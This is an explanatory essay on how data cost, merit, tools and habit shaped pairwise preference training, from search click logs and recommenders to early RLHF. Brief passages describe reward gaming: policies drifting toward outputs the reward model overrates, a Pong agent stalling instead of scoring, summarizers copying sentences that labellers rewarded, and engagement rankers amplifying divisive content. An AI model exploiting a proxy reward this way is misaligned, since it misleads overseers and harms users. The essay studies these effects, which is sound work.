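# How cheap data shaped which alignment methods became standard

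## Kinds of feedback, what they cost, and how to test whether cost decided

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as the people who build and use it intend. For conversational systems, much of that work is training on feedback, in which people or programs judge the system's outputs and training makes the highly rated ones more common. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI presented as crucial to the success of ChatGPT. RLHF usually relies on a person's choice between two answers, although people could also correct an answer, explain what is wrong with it or write a better one. Developers may have settled on such choices because they were cheap to collect, because they worked, or because they suited the field's existing software and habits.

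### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can reproduce a lot of information but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and the calendar. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped.

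Developers call that further training post-training. OpenAI described the classic recipe in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first write demonstrations, which are examples of the desired output, for the model to imitate. People then make pairwise comparisons by reading two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements as a score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score highly.

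That last step needs a constraint, because the reward model is only an approximation and a language model optimized hard enough against it will drift toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the model trained on demonstrations.

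According to Lambert, the InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Later recipes are much larger. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples in the first step, most of them written by AI models, and about a million comparisons. It then added reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether an answer matches the correct one or software passes a test. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models, for example in mathematics or code, and merging their skills into one model.

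### What each kind of feedback asks of people

The main kinds of feedback differ a good deal in the work they demand.

| Feedback | What a person does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes or performs the desired output | A complete example to imitate |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads two outputs and picks one | The better of the two |
| Rating | Reads one output and grades it, say from 1 to 5 | A grade for that output |
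| Thumbs signal | Clicks approval or disapproval of one output | One yes or no, with nothing to compare |
| Step label | Judges a single step in a chain of reasoning | The place where the reasoning went wrong |
| Implicit feedback | Uses the service as usual | An engagement log of clicks, watching or continued chat |
| AI feedback | Writes instructions for an AI judge | Judgements in almost any quantity |
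| Verifiable reward | Supplies an answer key or a test | Right or wrong, automatically |

The usual argument for collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations is that they take less effort. Liu and colleagues say that good written answers are slow and expensive to collect at scale, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal answer. They add that some qualities, such as tone and politeness, have no single correct answer for anyone to write down. This last argument is about the merit of comparisons, so it would hold even if writers worked for free.

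### What "cheap" can mean

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs under one cent, making the human comparison at least about 100 times as expensive. The price per label also excludes much of the expense of collecting human data. Companies usually buy human comparisons from a vendor, and a contract Lambert counts as small costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer has to write detailed instructions beforehand and can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

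Annotators can compare short answers faster than they can write one, because comparing only requires reading. This advantage presumably shrinks with long answers or whole programs, which also take time to read carefully. The availability of skilled annotators is a separate limit, and more money does not immediately remove it. According to Lambert, vendors book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead, so a team that needs them sooner may have to wait.

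Some feedback is cheap because a running service produces it as a byproduct. The image generator Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each request, and the user's pick serves as a comparison that nobody had to commission. But somebody must first build a service with many users, so a university group may be unable to get such data at any price, even though it costs a large company almost nothing.

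Quality control is the least visible cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias they all share, so a developer who saves money by using AI labels may have to do more work later to check what the model learned from them. Feedback that is low in one kind of cost is often high in another. For example, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes almost no money or time to collect, but it is very hard to find out why the user clicked.

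RLHF as a whole was never the cheap option, so low cost alone cannot explain its adoption. Lambert describes it as requiring more computing, data and time than training on demonstrations. Comparisons also become less useful as models change, because they work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, whereas a demonstration does not depend on which model will learn from it. The cost explanation therefore has to be narrower. Once a team wanted a signal about which answers are better, the least expensive way to get it from people was to have them choose between two outputs.

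### From choices to scores

A reward model needs numbers and a comparison supplies only a winner. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, bridges the gap. It gives each output a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers output a to output b:

P(a preferred to b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

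Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, judges don't need to agree on what a score of 2 means.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. If a is the answer the person chose, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

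loss = −log σ(r_a − r_b)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer, as predicted, and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The unexpected choice also changes the scores about 2.7 times as much. Over many thousands of pairs, these small corrections produce a model that can score answers no person has read.

The formula fits comparisons closely and other feedback less well. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single output, so the formula has no difference to compute. Developers can train a reward model on single outputs marked right or wrong with an ordinary classification loss, but Lambert notes that open-source RLHF software offers less support for such models. He also describes early work at Anthropic in which people rated which of two answers they preferred, and how strongly, on an eight-point scale. The company then reduced each rating to a win or loss for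 training. Cost cannot explain this step, since the company had already collected the finer ratings. Perhaps those ratings were too noisy to help, or perhaps everyone just used the two-way formula.

### Merit, tools and habit

The simplest alternative to the cost explanation is that the standard methods gave better results. Lambert leans toward this view. Many companies doubted in 2023 that they needed RLHF, and he says those that adopted it early did better. The reason he gives is that a demonstration shows a model one thing to say, while a comparison also shows it what to avoid.

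Which method gets "better results", however, depends on the tests used. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe how a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tests its field has adopted. Using the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a well-known test suite, they ranked the models again on every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another. The concern applies with some force to RLHF, because users of Arena, a popular test of chat models, choose between two answers. A method that trains on such choices has an obvious advantage there, regardless of its other merits.

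An idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is superior. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for such cases. Her main example is the neural network, the technology behind today's language models. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at the matrix multiplication that neural networks need. Progress came after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. A task that took Google 16,000 processor cores in 2012 took another team two cores and four graphics chips a year later. Software also favoured rival approaches that relied on logical rules, because these suited LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI research until the mid-1990s. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.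 The same difficulty applies to any claim that data cost decided which alignment methods became standard.

Economists explain habit through path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to persist because tools, skills and further choices grow around it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the example of the typewriter keyboard, whose layout came out of an effort to stop the type bars of one early machine from jamming. Touch typing then developed on that layout, employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout employers had bought. David named three conditions for such lock-in: the parts of the system must fit together, the system must become cheaper to use as more people join, and people must be unable to recover what they have invested in it. Preference data seems to meet all three to some degree. Datasets, training code and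 instructions to annotators have to match, shared code and data make the common format cheaper for the next team, and a team that has spent half a million dollars on comparisons cannot convert them into step labels.

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) uses a mathematical model to show that when technologies improve with use, adopters can settle on an inefficient one. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the numbers. Technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, and technique B gives 4. B improves faster, so after 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31. But because nobody has adopted B, it still offers each newcomer only 4, so each chooses A. If cheap data gave one alignment method the better start, cost and habit would both explain its success, since developers would have adopted it for its low cost and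 kept it out of habit after the price gap closed.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute how often lock-in happens. In Puffert's summary, they argue that people who can foresee a better outcome and coordinate have every incentive to reach it. The owner of technique B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and profit later. They also cite studies that put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY at no more than two to six percent. Puffert replies that early adopters seldom know the later payoffs. A rich AI company resembles the owner of technique B, since it can pay for costly feedback if it expects a return. Lock-in is therefore probably a weaker explanation for the leading companies than for researchers who depend on shared data and code.

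### A measured case from genetics

Direct measurements of how available data affects a field's direction are rare, and the best comes from outside AI. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) is named after the parable of searching under the lamppost because the light is there. The researchers first ran a game with 180 participants. Over two rounds, groups of five chose among five mountains, each with a hidden gem of low, medium or high value, and everyone saw the first round's results. When the experimenters revealed a medium-value gem at the start, players explored much less. The group's chance of finding a high-value gem fell by 56% compared with games that began with no information, and its earnings fell by about 5%. Revealing a low-value gem did not cause these losses.

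The paper then tests for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. It compares diseases whose best candidate gene by 2000 was of middling promise with diseases whose early candidates were all weak. The first group was less likely to see a breakthrough, by 16 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 11 in its main comparison. Early promise might reflect something about the disease itself, so the paper also uses a difference in research cost. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if laboratory mice have a counterpart, and such genes entered the literature 2.6 years sooner on average. It is largely luck whether these genes are middling candidates for a particular disease. An analysis using this chance variation also found fewer breakthroughs and longer delays for diseases with a middling early candidate.

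The mouse genes are solid evidence that low cost affects what scientists study first. The harm to later discovery depends on the early find being good enough to tempt researchers, and on their being able to wait for others to do the risky exploring and then share the benefit. Among diseases with the fewest researchers, the drop in breakthroughs was 17 points, while those with the most showed no significant drop. AI companies compete hard, so this evidence suggests that a streetlight effect is more likely in open academic work than among the leading laboratories.

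### Telling the explanations apart

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether data cost decided, and the explanations predict different things for each.

| Evidence | If data cost decided | If merit decided | If tools, computing cost or habit decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons authors gave | The price or speed of collecting data | Better results | Existing code, hardware or precedent |
| Behaviour after prices changed | Methods change soon after | Methods stay, unless results change too | Methods change when tools do |
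| A format that has lost its price advantage | Fades | Stays if it still performs best | Stays regardless |
| A costly method whose data became cheap | Revives | Revives only if it performs well | Revives once software supports it |

None of these is decisive alone. Authors may cite cost to excuse a choice they made for other reasons, or leave it out because everyone knew. Price changes are better evidence, but prices and quality have often changed together. Lambert says AI models became dependable judges when GPT-4 arrived, so a team that switched to AI labels afterwards may have been responding to better labels as much as cheaper ones. Comparing teams at the same date avoids some of this problem. Lambert reports that doubt about RLHF lasted longest among open research groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, while richer companies went ahead. The method was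 the same for both, but the companies also had more computing power and staff.

The last row of the table covers methods that cost may have held back. Here, a method is "neglected" if developers use it less than its results warrant. Low use alone doesn't make a method neglected, since it may have performed badly, and a method that nobody has tried at a reasonable scale has no results to judge it by. The definition leaves out cost because cost is the explanation being tested for the gap between a method's results and its use.

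## How click logs led search and recommendation to pairwise training

Search researchers were training on comparisons long before ChatGPT. Joachims (2002) begins *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* by objecting that earlier methods for learning to rank web pages needed experts to judge how relevant each page was to a query, which made those methods "difficult and expensive to apply". Asking users was no better, because few would answer. But a search engine that handles millions of queries a day can record which results people click "at very low cost", and Joachims proposed training on those records.

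### Why a click is only a comparison

Joachims argues that the obvious approach, counting each click as a vote for the page, is a mistake because users click the most promising page among those they saw. Most people look at only the first ten or so results, so they may never see a far better page at rank 40. He cites data from a university search engine that used three ranking methods. People judged the methods to differ substantially in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3.

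A click supports a comparison between the chosen result and those the user passed over. In Joachims's example, someone searches for "support vector machine", the name of a machine-learning method, gets ten links and clicks the first, third and seventh. If the user read from top to bottom, the clicks imply five pairs: the third link is preferred to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth.

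| Clicked link | Skipped links above it | Inferred pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 3 | 2 | 3 over 2 |
| 7 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 7 over 2, 7 over 4, 7 over 5, 7 over 6 |

The clicks give no order among links 1, 3 and 7, and no information about links 8 to 10, which the user may never have read.

Standard learning algorithms expected a label for each page, such as relevant or not relevant, so they could not use such pairs. Joachims built an algorithm that could. He had chosen click logs because they were cheap, and he designed the training around the only kind of judgement they could provide.

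### Learning a ranking from pairs

The result was the ranking support vector machine. It describes each page by a list of features, such as how well the page's title matches the query and whether Google ranks the page in its top ten. The page's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight that the algorithm learns. For every pair, the algorithm tries to make the clicked page outscore the skipped one by at least 1:

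score(clicked) ≥ score(skipped) + 1 − ξ

The quantity ξ is the shortfall, and it is never negative. If link 3 scores 2.4 and link 2 scores 1.9, the order is right but the gap is only 0.5, so ξ is 0.5. If link 2 scored 2.9 instead, the order would be wrong and ξ would be 1.5. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ

The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much the shortfalls count. Because only the difference between two pages' features matters, the problem has the same form as ordinary classification with a support vector machine, and Joachims could solve it by adapting SVM-light, a program he had written himself. Convenient software probably played some part in the move to pairwise training, alongside cheap data.

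Joachims tested the method on a search engine that merged results from Google, MSNSearch and three others. About 20 people at the University of Dortmund used it for three weeks in 2001, and he trained the ranking on their clicks from 260 queries. He then interleaved the learned ranking with a rival ranking so that users could not tell which had supplied a link. Against Google, users clicked more of the learned ranking's top links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, with no difference on the other 46. This was a good result for so little data, but the learned ranking had Google's placement of each page as an input and only had to suit one group of AI researchers and students. The test showed that clicks could adapt a search engine to its users, but not that they could replace expert judgements from the start.

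The field had also used comparisons before. Joachims cites earlier algorithms that learned to order items from explicit judgements. In 2005 Christopher Burges and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, introduced RankNet, a neural network that learned from pairs of search results. It used the same function of a score difference as the Bradley-Terry model. RankNet's pairs came from relevance grades that human judges had assigned. The developers already had these grades and still converted them into pairs, so cheap data cannot be the only reason for using pairs.

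### Position bias and a randomised fix

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) points out a serious flaw in click pairs. Every pair in the 2002 scheme prefers a result to one shown above it, so an algorithm could satisfy all the pairs by reversing the order of the results. In one early experiment, Joachims had added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked page, ranking it above other candidates chosen at random. These pairs kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original, but they didn't represent preferences that users had expressed.

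The underlying difficulty is position bias, people's tendency to click results near the top whatever their relevance. On a search engine for the arXiv archive of scientific papers, users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when researchers moved it into first or second place. In a separate study, experimenters secretly swapped the top two Google results for some volunteers. Where experts judged the second of the swapped results more relevant, volunteers still clicked the top result 12 times out of 36 and the second only 9 times.

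Radlinski and Joachims's remedy, called FairPairs, works as follows:

1. The search engine groups neighbouring results into pairs, choosing at random between first with second, third with fourth and so on, or second with third, fourth with fifth and so on.
2. It swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of one half.
3. When a user clicks the lower result in a pair, it records a vote for that result over the one above.

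Suppose pages A and B each appear above the other 100 times. Users click A 20 times when it is below B, and click B 12 times when it is below A. Position affected both counts equally, so the difference is evidence that A is more relevant. The method ignores clicks on the upper result because eye-tracking studies found that people often haven't looked at the result just below the one they click.

FairPairs moves each result by at most one place, so the rankings stay almost as useful to users. The researchers ran it on the arXiv search engine for about three months, covering 44,399 queries. As a check, they placed the fiftieth result among the first eight, expecting it to be worse than its neighbours, and the votes confirmed this. They also proved that with enough data the votes lead to the correct ranking, provided that users respond to relevance and not to, say, a misleadingly attractive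 summary. The fix costs almost nothing, but it requires control of a live search engine.

### From skipped results to untouched products

Online shops and video services have weaker evidence of preference than search engines do. A search user probably saw the results above the one they clicked, but a shop's purchase log doesn't show whether a customer noticed the other products. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012), first presented in 2009, still turns such logs into pairs. Its method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, assumes that a user prefers every item they have bought, viewed or clicked to every item they have not. If a customer bought two of a shop's five products, the method pairs each purchase with each of the other three products, which gives six pairs. One of the paper's datasets had 426,612 purchases from a shop with 4,000 products, which gives about 1.7 billion pairs.

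The usual alternative to pairwise training was to label the items a user had clicked 1 and all others 0. But the unclicked items include the ones the system will later have to recommend. A model that fitted those labels perfectly would score every unclicked item 0 and could not rank them. Pairwise training only requires clicked items to score above unclicked ones, so the model can still rank the unclicked items.

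To derive a loss, Rendle and colleagues look for the model parameters Θ that are most probable given the pairs. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to

P(pairs | Θ) × P(Θ)

They assume that users act independently and that each pair is independent of the others, so the first factor is a product with one term per pair. Each term is the probability that user u prefers item i to item j, which they set to σ(x_ui − x_uj), where x_ui is the model's score for that user and item. For the second factor they assume that the parameters follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The logarithm of that distribution is, up to a constant, −λ‖Θ‖², a penalty on large parameters. Taking the logarithm of the whole expression and reversing its sign gives

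loss = −Σ log σ(x_ui − x_uj) + λ‖Θ‖²

Apart from the penalty, this is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with a separate set of scores for each user. Liu, Luo and Wang (2023) state this connection in *Debiased Pairwise Learning from Positive-Unlabeled Implicit Feedback*. Rendle and colleagues derived the formula without citing Bradley and Terry, which suggests that people use it because it suits paired data and not only because earlier researchers did.

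The paper also offers some evidence that pairwise training works better. The researchers compared training methods on the shop's purchases and on a sample of Netflix ratings, from which they removed the stars to leave only a record of who had rated which film. On the Netflix data, a model trained with the pairwise loss did about as well using 8 numbers for each user and film as the same kind of model did using 128 numbers and a rival loss that scored items one at a time. Both methods used the same free data, so its cost cannot explain the gap. However, the test measured how often a held-out item outranked one the user had not touched, which favoured the pairwise loss because, as the paper notes, that loss is a smooth approximation of almost exactly the same quantity.

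The assumption about untouched items causes errors of its own, because a user may simply not have found something they would like. Liu, Luo and Wang propose a correction. Suppose that the user would enjoy 10% of untouched items, and that the model gives a liked item a 77% chance of beating a random untouched one. Against an untouched item the user would enjoy, its chance should average 50%. Its corrected chance of beating an item the user doesn't want is therefore (0.77 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9, or 80%. The developer has to supply the 10% figure, though. Asking users would be a direct way to find it, but logs were supposed to avoid that expense.

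### Why YouTube trained on watching

YouTube collected explicit feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and survey answers, but mostly left it out of training. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos and a second ranks them. The first network was trained on watch history, with each completed video as a positive example, because YouTube had orders of magnitude more watch history than explicit feedback. Watch history also covered obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated. Covington et al. acknowledge that this signal is noisy and that YouTube rarely knew whether users were satisfied.

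This is an argument from supply more than from price, because thumbs are nearly free too, but most users don't give them.

Cheap logs did not commit YouTube to pairs, either. An earlier version of the system had used a ranking loss, but the 2016 network learned to pick the watched video out of the whole collection:

P(video i) = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Here s_i is the score of video i for a given user, and the sum runs over all the videos. To reduce computation, training compared each watched video with several thousand randomly sampled others. With only two videos in the sum, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model, so YouTube was still learning from relative scores, but with thousands of alternatives at once instead of one. Engagement logs seem to suit training on relative judgements in general, of which pairwise comparisons are the simplest kind.

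The second network predicted watch time instead of clicks. YouTube says it chose watch time because it realised in 2011 that people were clicking on videos they didn't want. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, for example, might click through several videos of fans talking about the match before finding any tennis. YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012 and kept it despite an immediate 20% drop in views.

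*Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) describes the method, which is a small modification of ordinary click prediction. Training weights each clicked video in proportion to its watch time and counts each unclicked video once. The model's odds then equal total watch time divided by the number of unclicked videos. If YouTube shows 1,000 recommendations, and users click 10 and watch for a total of 3,000 seconds, the odds are 3,000 / 990, or 3.03. This is close to the true average of 3 seconds per recommendation because people click only about 1% of what they see.

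YouTube switched from clicks to watch time because clicks were a poor measure of what people wanted. Cost cannot explain the switch, since the two are about equally cheap to log, but it probably does explain why YouTube chose another signal it could record automatically.

Netflix kept asking users for their opinions but made them easier to give. In 2017 it replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up or down, after tests in which, according to the company, users gave three times as many ratings with thumbs. Each rating is less informative, though, because a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a film someone loved from one they quite liked.

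### When people engage with things they don't want

Watch time is better evidence of interest than a click, but people can watch for an hour and regret it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that the problem is inferring what people want from their behaviour at all. Their mathematical model gives each user two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. When the impulse to continue is strong enough, the user continues, even if they would have chosen to stop on reflection. A long session can therefore mean that the content was valuable or just that it was hard to stop watching. Even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can make them worse off by maximising engagement. How often this happens depends on the content, because engagement is a good guide when people value the things that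 tempt them.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested for such a gap on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

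The table shows the average difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers normally vary.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading a political tweet | −0.17 |
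| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the algorithm picked tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service, so it was succeeding by its own measure.

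These effects are modest and come from a single snapshot. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. The comparison with recent tweets from the same accounts still strengthens the design, because it rules out the possibility that users saw angry tweets only because they followed angry people.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person by re-ranking the roughly 20 collected tweets according to that person's answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the opposing side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Re-ranking so few tweets is a weak guide to what a full platform could do, but the result suggests that asking people what they want has its own problems.

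### Surveys as the costlier correction

Live platforms rarely have such answers, and Milli and colleagues give this scarcity as the reason that engagement remains the main target for ranking. YouTube says that it asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few viewers fill in surveys, it uses the answers it gets to train a model, similar to a reward model, that predicts how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of training to check those predictions.

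The surveys supplement the logs. YouTube's help pages in 2026 list satisfaction surveys as a way to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time", but also say that the homepage relies mainly on watch history. The trade publication PPC Land quotes YouTube director Todd Beaupré as saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". None of these accounts states how much weight the surveys carry, so it is hard to tell how much they change what people see.

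More survey answers would not solve every problem, because a false video can still satisfy viewers. YouTube gives the example of a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore pays for more expensive judgements from trained evaluators, who assess how accurate and trustworthy videos are with help from experts, such as doctors on medical topics. YouTube then trains models to extend these assessments to the rest of the site. After it began demoting what it calls borderline content in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

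## How bought comparisons became the standard for language models, 2017 to 2022

Search engines and video sites could infer preferences from logs of what their users did. The researchers who developed RLHF had no such logs, because the systems they wanted to train did not have users yet. They had to pay people for each judgement, so cost was a concern from the start. The method took shape between 2017 and 2022 in six projects, four at OpenAI (the first shared with DeepMind) and two at Anthropic.

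### Judging simulated robots in seconds

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Researchers usually wrote the reward as a formula, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to learn the reward from people instead. They wanted a method that worked for behaviour people could recognise but not demonstrate, that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems, and that was "economical with user feedback".

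The last requirement ruled out having a person score everything the system did. Reinforcement learning could need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch it all would have been far too expensive. The researchers had people judge less than 1% of the practice and trained a reward model to judge the rest. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The system practised, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
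2. A person watched pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell".
3. The reward model adjusted its predictions to fit the choices collected so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. If R is the sum of those rewards over the clip, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

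P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

With sums of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. That lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 84%, and caps every prediction at 95%.

Christiano and colleagues designed much of their method to save human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a task. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. They found that people needed a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, while for longer clips the judging time grew with the length. They therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time still grew with length. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds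 to compare a pair.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had the true reward formula, on eight simulated robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a racing game, but never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

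Christiano and colleagues gave the first price for this kind of data in a footnote. Training a system on an Atari game took about a day and cost about $25 in rented computing. Collecting 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than one cent per label. The $36 excludes the work of finding and instructing the contractors. (Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more in 2026.) Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little point in reducing the number of labels much further, since computing already cost about as much as the labeling.

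### Comparisons against scores

Most of this saving came from the reward model, which would also have saved time if people had given scores instead. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores. They offered no figures to support this.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested whether a reward model learned better from comparisons than from exact scores. A program that knew the true reward took the place of the human judge and either picked the better clip of each pair or reported each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the two kinds of answer gave different results from game to game, and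 neither was consistently better.

The program made no mistakes and cost nothing, so neither human error nor price can explain the results on the robot tasks. Those results are some evidence for the merit of comparisons, but only on tasks whose rewards vary greatly in size.

### Four texts at a time

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, after earlier work on robots. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and bought labels from Scale AI, a company that hires freelancers to label data. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles.

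Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip, because the labeller first has to read the passage or article. The researchers spread this cost by showing four candidate texts for each passage and asking for the best. The reward model then predicted the choice with

P(text i chosen) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

If the four texts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the labeller has a 53% chance of choosing the first. With two texts, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

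In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated the model's writing from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the researchers found it hard to tell whether a labeller was doing the job well. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The switch to choices was therefore partly about the cost of supervising strangers, which the price of a label doesn't include.

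That cost could be large. Scale AI mixed test questions into the work and removed freelancers who failed them. Ziegler and colleagues note that for a short project, the test answers and discarded work could easily outnumber the labels they used.

The style tasks needed little data. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices instead made almost no difference.

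### What the labellers rewarded

Summarising went less well. The researchers bought 60,000 labels for each summarising task, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, though they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

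The one real advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

Labellers preferred copied sentences even to good human summaries, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues' explanation is that a labeller can check for copying very quickly, so those who mainly looked for it could work faster. If they are right, the labellers saved effort just as the researchers had, and the model learned from their shortcut. Agreement was also poor. Two authors picked the same text out of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, but an author and a hired labeller agreed only about 40% of the time.

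The researchers partly blamed how they had collected the labels. In the 2017 project, training on comparisons collected only at the start had produced strange behaviour, such as a Pong player that kept the ball in play forever without trying to score. So Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously, always on output from the latest version of the model. Continuous collection helped with summaries but not with style. It also let a bug in any part of the system stop everything, and a bad labeller's work might already have been used in training by the time anyone noticed.

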